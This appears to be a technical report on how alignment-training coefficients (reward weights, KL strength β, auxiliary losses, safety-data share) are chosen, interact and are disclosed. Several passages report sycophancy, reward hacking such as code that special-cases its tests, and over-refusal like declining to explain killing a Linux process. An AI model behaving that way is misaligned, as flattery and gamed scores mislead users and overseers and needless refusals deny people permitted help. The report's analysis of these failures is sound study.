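# Objective-mixing coefficients in alignment training: how they are chosen, what they change and what is reported

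## Which goals are mixed in alignment training, and which numbers set the mix?

Alignment training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant that people can use safely. Its goals can conflict. For example, refusing every doubtful request makes a model unhelpful, and always pleasing users sometimes requires misleading them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post of 2 May 2025 about a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew because it flattered users, attributes a model's final behaviour to the set of reward signals used in training and "their relative weighting". The post lists signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, but it doesn't give the weight of any of them.

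An objective-mixing coefficient is a number, set by the developer, that determines how much one training goal counts relative to the others. Most training runs contain several, and some do not look like weights, such as the proportion of safety examples in a dataset. This report covers how developers choose these numbers, how much changing them changes a model, and whether an outsider can judge which of two alignment methods is better without knowing the coefficients.

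### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Because it continues the pattern of its input, it may respond to a question about the capital of France with further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example Lambert (2026) gives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Everything developers do to change this behavior is called post-training.

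Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate those responses by raising the probability it gives them. They control the balance between goals mainly through their choice of examples.

Imitation training doesn't compare better answers with worse ones, so developers also collect preference data. A human or machine rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer then fits a reward model to many such choices. This is typically a language model with its final layer altered to output a single score. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* depends only on the difference between their scores. That probability equals σ(score of *a* − score of *b*), where σ is a curve that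 maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its classic algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much a batch of responses can push the policy in one direction. PPO also trains an extra network to predict the reward, so that a response counts as good only if its reward is higher than predicted.

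Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the extra network and compares each response with a group of other responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores responses with a check, such as whether code passes a test or the final answer is correct, instead of a learned reward model. Developers often combine the two, and *SAW* (2026), a paper on weighting several rewards, calls GRPO the de facto algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models.

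The order and number of stages vary a good deal. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced RLVR as a new final stage after SFT and preference tuning. By Lambert's figures, the three stages used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts respectively. In some 2026 recipes, developers instead train specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then train one final model to match the specialists on responses that the final model writes. Part of the mixing then happens when the specialists are combined, though each specialist's own training also has coefficients.

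### One objective, four kinds of coefficient

A single expression can hold the pieces that the literature tends to write separately:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;-\; \sum_j \lambda_j L_j(\pi)$$

$$D_s = (1-s)\,D_{\mathrm{other}} + s\,D_{\mathrm{safety}}$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response and π the policy. The expectation 𝔼 is the average over prompts from the pool $D_s$ and the policy's responses to them. Each $r_i$ is a reward signal with weight $w_i$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the starting point of the stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it. Each $L_j$ is an auxiliary loss, an extra quantity to minimize, with strength $\lambda_j$. The share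 of safety data is *s*. Few stages use every term. Plain SFT, for instance, has no reward, and its loss is an imitation loss.

**The reward weights, w.** Suppose a user holds a false belief and the model can either correct it or agree. The correction scores 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while agreement scores 0 and 0.9. If the two weights add up to 1, the correction earns the higher reward as long as the weight on approval is below 0.625. Above that, training favors agreement, even though the signals are measured just as well. If a signal's weight is near zero, training barely rewards the model for what that signal measures.

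In their survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) regard the difficulty as structural because a single score can combine correctness, safety and user preference only as a weighted sum. Somebody has to tune the weights by hand, and the parts may pull the policy in conflicting directions. They warn that giving too much weight to an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity, can displace the main goal. They also cite the training report of GLM-4.5V, a model that handles images and text, whose developers saw a weak reward signal for one capability disrupt training in other domains.

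With GRPO, only the ratios between the weights matter. *DVAO* (2026), another paper on training with several rewards, describes the usual procedure, in which the trainer adds up the weighted rewards, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread. Multiplying every weight by ten therefore changes nothing. *SAW* lists alternatives to fixed weights on raw rewards. Some methods rescale each reward separately before combining them, and others search during training for a compromise in which no goal can gain without another losing.

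**The KL coefficient, β.** To compute the KL penalty, the trainer takes a response the policy has written, subtracts its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy, and multiplies the difference by β. The classic PPO set-up subtracts the result from the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The first is that a reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves too far from that text. The second is that without the penalty, the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

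Leaving the auxiliary losses aside, and writing *R* for the weighted sum of rewards, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability and one of them earns one more point of reward. At β = 10, the best policy favours that response by about 1.1 to 1, so training has had almost no effect. At β = 1 the odds are 2.7 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they are about 22,000 to 1. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so these odds are limits, not forecasts. Because *R* is divided by β, a reader can learn little from a value of β without knowing the scale of the rewards.

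Setting β too low leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people care about peaks and then declines. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they raise the score. A low β can still be reasonable, though. Several reasoning-model projects, including Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero, removed the penalty altogether because their runs were long, they wanted the policy to explore, and a check of the final answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

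**The auxiliary coefficients, λ.** Reinforcement learning can damage skills that it does not reward. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the model's scores on public language benchmarks fell during RLHF. According to Lambert, OpenAI addressed this by adding next-word prediction on pretraining text to the objective, weighted by λ. The added term does nothing to prevent such losses when λ is zero. If λ is very large, the term dominates and the policy goes back to predicting web text regardless of the rewards. Other works often call this coefficient γ or α.

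If the **safety-data share, *s***, is zero, the stage contains no examples of how to treat a dangerous request, and the model's response to one depends on what it learned in earlier stages. A very high *s* makes over-refusal more likely. The textbook case, which Lambert retells from the time of Llama 2's chat models in 2023, is an assistant that refuses to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, saying that it is wrong to harm living beings. Lambert attributes this partly to training, but also to system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model) and to the guidelines developers used to choose their data. The accepted remedy he reports is still to change the training data.

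*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes one such mixture. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, the total reward is the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a language term, each with a weight *w* of one. Within the reasoning term, accuracy and correct formatting also count equally. The language term measures how much of the model's reasoning is in the intended language. It lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because readers prefer reasoning in one language. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 in the first reinforcement learning stage and kept most settings for the second.

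In that recipe, DeepSeek assigned each general query to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the response. The two rewards are never summed for a single response, so the balance between them depends largely on the proportion of queries, *s*. The length of training also matters. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that more steps with them could lead the model to exploit the reward. The composite objective doesn't include the number of these steps, so it can differ between two runs with identical coefficients.

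### Where β enters direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective, with one reward and no auxiliary terms, but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began with the formula for the best policy given above and solved it for the reward. The result is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs, with $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

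$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss has no explicit KL term, but β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, because it multiplies both log-ratios. The loss assigns 90 per cent probability to the labelled preference when the expression inside σ is about 2.2. That requires a gap between the two log-ratios of 4.4 at β = 0.5 and 22 at β = 0.1, so the policy must move much further from its starting point at the lower value. β also scales each pair's contribution to the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, alongside a factor that is larger for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

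DPO has no reward weights. Raters already trade off the goals when they choose between a blunt, accurate answer and a kinder, vaguer one, so the balance depends on their instructions and on the make-up of the dataset, where *s* applies as before. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the probability of both can fall during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. Some developers therefore add an auxiliary imitation loss on the preferred response, weighted by λ.

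### The outcomes at stake

Six kinds of behaviour can show whether changing a coefficient matters. Harmful compliance means carrying out requests that a model should decline, and over-refusal means declining harmless ones. Measuring either alone makes little sense, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect record on harmful compliance. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, for example by writing code that special-cases the tests it has to pass. Honesty means making statements that are true as far as the model can tell, including statements about its own work. Task accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves, for instance in mathematics or programming.

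## Does the same coefficient mean the same thing in two training runs?

Published values of β span a factor of at least 5,000. DeepSeek set it to 0.001 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default for DPO, and *Tulu 3* used 5 in its preference stage. Each of these values multiplies a different quantity, so a larger β does not mean that a model stayed closer to its reference model.

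### Only the ratio of reward to β matters

The formula for the best policy, given earlier without proof, takes a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is an average over the policy's own responses:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

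$$J(\pi)=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one over all responses. Call its actual sum Z(x), and divide by it to get a proper distribution π\*. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

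Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. Rafailov and colleagues prove in a lemma that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect, since this multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. Developers can thus shift rewards to average zero without changing what β means, but rescaling the rewards does change it.

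Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. At β = 1 the second answer's share is 0.1 × e, or 0.272, out of a total of 0.9 + 0.272, which is 0.23. Other settings give:

| Rewards | β | Final probability of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
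| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.9996 |

The effect of β also depends on the reference model. If it gave the second answer a probability of only 0.001, the best policy would raise that to 0.003 at β = 1 and to 0.96 at β = 0.1.

Reward scales differ for reasons unrelated to how much anyone values the goal. A check of a final answer usually gives a reward of 0 or 1 by convention. The scale of a reward model fitted under the Bradley–Terry assumption depends on how consistently its raters agree. A gap of one point means that they prefer the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time, and the gap widens as agreement increases. The same β therefore constrains the policy less when raters nearly always agree than when they often split.

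### A reward weight needs a spread

The same problem affects the weights on reward signals. Suppose a developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and style a weight of 0.2, and the standard deviation is 1 for accuracy scores and 4 for style scores. A response one standard deviation better in accuracy gains 0.8 points, and a response one standard deviation better in style gains 0.2 × 4, which is also 0.8. The two signals have equal influence despite the four-to-one weights. To give accuracy four times the influence of style, the developer would need weights of about 0.94 and 0.06.

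GRPO and similar algorithms compare only responses to the same prompt, so the relevant spread is the one among those responses. This spread changes during training. When half of the responses pass a formatting check, the standard deviation of its reward is 0.5. When 99 per cent pass, it is 0.1, so the check has a fifth of the influence it had before, even though its weight is the same. Methods that rescale each reward separately, such as *GDPO* (2026), make the weights reflect the rewards' relative influence much more closely.

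### Standardised rewards change β from prompt to prompt

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is √(p(1−p)) for a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate *p*. This changes the gap between a pass and a fail from 1 to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 3.3 at 10 per cent and 10 at 1 per cent. A β of 0.1 on standardised rewards therefore acts like a β on raw rewards of 0.05 at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 0.03 at 10 per cent and 0.01 at 1 per cent. The penalty also weakens relative to the reward on prompts that the model almost always solves.

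GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which cancels the reward scale. Assuming a large group and an exact KL gradient, GRPO at β = 1 raises the probability of the second answer in the earlier example from 0.1 to about 0.45, whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 100. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation at that probability is close to 0.5, so dividing by it increases the gap between the rewards from 1 to about 2. A developer who wants the reward to count for more must change β, because rescaling the rewards has no effect.

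*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives a general version of this result for pass-or-fail rewards. With raw rewards, the divergence between the starting policy and the best policy has a lower bound of p(1−p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate. This bound is about five times larger at a pass rate of 50 per cent than at 5 per cent. With standardised rewards, the divergence is roughly 1/(2β²) at any pass rate. The approximation holds when β is large, so it is a poor guide to the actual distance in a run with β = 0.001, but the direction of the effect follows simply from dividing by the standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that this division weights each prompt by a factor that depends on the sampled responses and the current policy, so the average update is generally no longer the gradient of the objective the developer wrote down.

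A coefficient's effect can differ even between runs described as GRPO, because variants treat the reward standard deviation differently. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits the division and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. Some trainers divide by one standard deviation for all prompts. This changes the reward scale, but according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), only the per-prompt version adapts the factor to each prompt. The effect also depends on where the KL penalty is applied. If a trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardising, the division rescales both and preserves their ratio. Standard GRPO applies the penalty separately, so the division rescales only the reward.

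Evidence on whether the division affects results is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when a reward model supplied noisy, closely spaced scores. Removing it made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested several variants on grade-school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, and the standard method reached 0.526. The difference between the methods was about as large as the difference between the seeds. But those runs lasted only 80 steps, and every variant was still improving. The KL penalty is also zero at first when a policy starts at its reference model, so a short run is a weak test of anything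 that alters β.

### How the trainer counts the penalty

The KL divergence between two models over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Suppose the log-ratio between policy and reference averages 0.02 per token over a 500-token response, for a total of 10. With β = 0.1, a penalty summed over tokens is 1, the same size as the reward for a correct answer. If the code averages the penalty over tokens but still gives a single reward for the whole response, the penalty is 0.002, and β would have to be 50 to have the same effect.

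Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write out GRPO's objective in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. It averages the reward term and the KL penalty together over the tokens of each response. Every token carries the reward term of its response, so dividing by length scales both terms equally and keeps their balance within a response the same. It does change the balance between responses, because each token in a longer response counts for less.

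**Estimators.** Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence over all possible responses, so trainers estimate it from the responses they sample. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref). A popular alternative, K3, is

$$\mathrm{K3}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}$$

If a position has two possible tokens, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5 while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75, then K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second. K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14, the true divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives another unbiased estimator, called the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. Other choices change the average. AlpacaFarm, an early open implementation of RLHF, sets negative estimates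 to zero, which reduces variance but biases the result, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes. In the two-token example, setting negative K1 values to zero raises the average penalty from 0.14 to 0.35, as if β were roughly two and a half times as large.

An unbiased estimate of the penalty can still produce the wrong update, depending on where the trainer puts it. A change in the policy alters the expected penalty by changing both the penalty on each response and how often the policy writes that response. When a trainer subtracts the estimate from the reward, as in classic PPO, the algorithm treats it as a fixed score, so the update reflects only the change in how often responses occur. When a trainer puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it, as in GRPO, the update reflects only the change in the penalty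 on each response.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences. Differentiating K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, because probabilities add up to one and any increase comes with an equal decrease elsewhere. The run then has no KL penalty at any value of β, only extra noise. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), with the two models swapped. The policy that is best under the swapped penalty is

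$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{rev}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{c-r(x,y)}$$

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. For the two answers with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and raw rewards of 0 and 1, the second answer ends up at:

| β | Intended penalty, KL(π‖π_ref) | Swapped penalty, KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |

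No conversion factor links the two columns, because the swapped penalty lets the policy move further at β = 1 but restricts it more at β = 0.1. The restriction is stronger at β = 0.1 because the swapped penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving an answer that the reference model would give approaches zero.

Tang and Munos also show that the strength of the K3 penalty depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The term in K3 that reduces variance, π_ref/π − 1, averages zero, so multiplying it by any number leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased. But when K3 is used in the loss, the gradient comes entirely from this term, so doubling it doubles the effective β and setting it to zero removes the penalty. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient.

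For responses of many tokens, penalties computed token by token leave out the effect of an early token on the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos conclude that differentiating K3 in the loss then doesn't give the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Zhang and colleagues identify a related problem when the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy. GRPO doesn't weight the K3 term by the ratio of new to old probabilities, as it should. The omission matters even when the two versions are identical, because the weight then equals one but still has a gradient, which supplies the part of the token-level update that differentiating K3 alone misses.

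### What estimator and placement do in real training runs

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested all four combinations of placing the K1 or K3 estimator in the reward or the loss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition math problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses per problem and did not divide the advantage by the standard deviation, which kept the reward scale fixed.

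| Estimator and placement | Gradient of the intended penalty? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Averages zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty where it remained stable, as the theory predicts. Qwen collapsed at every β when the team made four updates per batch of responses instead of one.

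After 250 steps at β = 0.05, the models trained with K1 in the reward beat those trained with K3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the science questions. In another experiment, models trained with the estimate in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for either estimator, also beat those trained with K3 in the loss alone.

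The instability results are strong evidence that the same β can have effects ranging from no penalty to a failed run. The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because the team compared the methods at equal β, which doesn't impose an equal constraint under the two stable methods. Higher β lowered performance under both, so part of K1's advantage could come from a looser effective penalty. However, K1 in the reward also did better at β = 0.005 in runs where the responses came from much older versions of the policy, which counts against that explanation. The team acknowledges that measurements of entropy and divergence during training didn't explain the gap.

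A reader often can't tell which combination a developer used. The team found that users of three popular training libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, need particular settings to get K1 in the reward. Tang and Munos trace the faulty gradients to open-source projects and to the pseudocode of well-known papers. DeepSeek applies its coefficient of 0.001 to K3 in the loss and uses standardised rewards, so the value isn't comparable with a β of 0.001 in classic PPO.

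### Why length-normalised losses use a much larger β

The β of 5 in Tulu 3 belongs to a modified form of DPO. The standard loss uses the log-ratio of the whole response, while the Tulu 3 version divides each log-ratio by the response's number of tokens:

$$\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

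When both responses have 300 tokens, a β of 5 in length-normalised DPO is equivalent to 5/300, or about 0.017, in standard DPO. At 50 tokens, it is equivalent to 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default. For longer responses, it is a weaker constraint than that default, even though the number is fifty times larger. No single conversion exists when the preferred and rejected responses differ in length. The value also varies within standard DPO, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation.

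Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model. Their loss multiplies each response's average log-probability per token by β and requires the preferred response to score higher than the other by a margin γ. They used a β between 2 and 2.5 in their four main settings and 10 in another, but searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. SimPO's β sets the scale on which the margin is measured, not the strength of a KL penalty, because the loss has no reference model. Dividing γ by β gives the required gap in average log-probability per token, which ranges from 0.12 to 0.8 across the four main settings.

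The effect of a coefficient also depends on the training data. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from an earlier paper that varied DPO's β on two kinds of preference pair. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43 to 33 per cent when the two responses were close in quality, but raised it from 7 to 31 per cent when they were far apart.

Fan and colleagues then ran a similar test of SimPO's margin. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate on close pairs from 3 to 49 per cent and hardly changed it on distant ones. They attribute the difference to the data, but they used β = 2 for the close pairs and β = 10 for the distant ones. The required gap per token, γ/β, therefore fell from 3 to 0.5 for the close pairs and only from 0.6 to 0.1 for the distant ones, so some of the contrast may come from the difference in β.

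### Shares of data and weights on added losses

A safety-data share can refer to examples, tokens or sampled prompts. Suppose one example in ten is a refusal of 50 tokens and the other responses have 500 tokens each. The share is 10 per cent by example and 1.1 per cent by token, and which figure describes the training depends on how the code averages the loss. The Tulu 3 developers discovered this problem when models trained with their own code did worse than models trained elsewhere. A common library averaged the loss within each small batch, so splitting a large batch to save memory could change the effective data mixture. Processing examples one at a time gave every example equal weight, whereas processing them together gave every token equal weight. The developers switched to a summed loss, which weights all tokens equally.

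In reinforcement learning, an objective's share of the prompts can be larger than its share of the training signal. GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so if every response to a safety prompt receives the same reward, the advantages are all zero and that prompt's rewards contribute nothing to the update. As the model learns to handle safety prompts reliably, their share of the training signal shrinks even though the sampling rate stays the same.

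The meaning of λ also depends on whether losses are summed or averaged over tokens, and sometimes on which term λ multiplies. In Meng and colleagues' list of preference methods, SLiC-HF applies λ to an imitation loss summed over the tokens of the preferred response. ORPO uses average log-probabilities, applies λ to the preference term and gives the imitation loss a fixed weight of one. Raising λ therefore increases the relative weight of imitation in SLiC-HF but reduces it in ORPO.

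### What to report with each coefficient

| Coefficient | Information a reader needs |
|---|---|
| KL strength, β | Spread of the total reward within a prompt and any standardisation; the reference model and whether it changes during training; the estimator; placement in the reward or the loss; sum or average over tokens |
| β in a preference loss | The exact formula; response lengths if the loss divides by them; how far apart the paired responses are; the margin, if any |
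| Reward weight, w | Spread of each signal within a prompt, at the start and later in training; whether standardisation comes before or after the rewards are added |
| Safety-data share, s | The unit of counting; how the loss is averaged; repeated examples; in reinforcement learning, the fraction of groups with no difference in reward |
| Auxiliary strength, λ | The term it multiplies; sum or average over tokens; typical size of both losses |

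Along with β, developers can report the directly measured KL divergence between the finished model and the reference model, stated per response or per token. This measurement can't replace β, because other settings also limit the divergence. Meng and colleagues measured a low divergence for SimPO, which has no KL penalty, and attributed it to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the model's resistance to forgetting.

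## How do developers choose the coefficients, and which do they disclose?

The technical report *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic and English models, describes the choice of β in one sentence. The developers ran a sweep over the learning rate, batch size and β for DPO, and settled on a β of 0.1. The chapter on preference alignment doesn't list the values they tried or the score they used to choose between them. It reports gains in instruction following and in the win rate on Vicuna, a set of chat questions, but these are gains from DPO as a whole and don't show what a different β would have done. The introduction also lists GRPO among the alignment methods, but the preference alignment chapter gives no coefficients for it.

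Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mentions "a variety of hyperparameter scans" and lists the final settings, including a KL coefficient of 0.001 and no entropy bonus (an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied). Other developers have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert names GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training.

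| Model | Training objective | Published coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO plus next-word prediction on pretraining text | β = 0.02; λ = 27.8 |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | PPO | β = 0.001; no entropy bonus |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | Length-normalised DPO | β = 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO | β = 0.001 in the first stage; equal weights on the reasoning, general and language rewards in the last |
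| GLM-5 and Kimi K3 (2026) | Reinforcement learning | No KL penalty |
| Jais 2 (2026) | DPO | β = 0.1 |

Even a published coefficient can be hard to interpret. InstructGPT's λ of 27.8 multiplies the gradient from pretraining text, but OpenAI also used eight pretraining examples for every response in reinforcement learning. That ratio adds to the weight on pretraining if the code sums over examples, but not if it averages over them. Later sections cover OpenAI's sweeps of β and λ.

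Anthropic's coefficient is easier to interpret. At β = 0.001, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model has reached 100 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) receives a penalty of 0.1 points. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, this penalty cancels only a barely noticeable improvement, one where raters prefer the better response 52.5 per cent of the time.

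Disclosure can also stop at the names of the goals, as it did in OpenAI's post on the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

### Steering towards a target divergence

Early work on RLHF for language models didn't always fix β in advance. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

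$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, cut off at 20 per cent in either direction. Suppose the target is 8 nats. A measured divergence of 8.8 is 10 per cent too high, so β rises by 1 per cent. A divergence of 12 is 50 per cent too high, but the cut-off limits the rise in β to 2 per cent. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double.

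One advantage of a divergence target over a fixed β is that it doesn't depend on the reward scale. If a developer doubles every reward, the controller raises β until the divergence returns to the target. Ziegler and colleagues also normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs, which made even their fixed values of β easier to compare.

The target depends on the length of the responses. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues set it to 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. The same target would allow only 0.016 nats per token in a 500-token answer.

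Developers still have to choose the target divergence. Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against divergence and found that a policy could earn more reward by moving further from the reference model, but its text became less natural. In the style tasks, the labellers judged only style, and the team relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty was therefore part of the definition of the goal, and choosing a target meant deciding how much coherence to give up for style.

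The controller can also fail. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control and a starting β of 0.05, in which the reward began to fall partway through training. The policy had diverged so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. The penalty is β times the divergence, and a controller like the 2019 one makes the problem worse because it keeps raising β for as long as the divergence is above the target. The paper uses the comparison to promote a rival algorithm, so there was little reason to search for a controller that worked better. It also reports that PPO without any KL control reached a higher reward than that algorithm, at a much larger divergence.

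Some researchers combine a controller with a search. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that finished more than 20 nats from the original model, because in the team's experience large divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This filter is sensible for finding a usable model, but another developer can't estimate from the surviving runs how likely a new run is to succeed.

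Developers can also reach a target divergence without a controller by choosing a fixed β for each run. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compares raw rewards with rewards passed through a function that flattens out at high scores. To compare policies at equal divergence, the researchers used a heuristic to predict the divergence each coefficient would produce. They list 46 coefficients. For helpfulness, these range from 0.081 to 0.222 with raw rewards and from 0.02 to 0.123 with transformed ones. The transformed reward needs a smaller β because it levels off once a response is good enough, so it moves the policy less. If the researchers had used the same β for both, they would have compared policies at different divergences and wrongly attributed part of the difference to the transformation.

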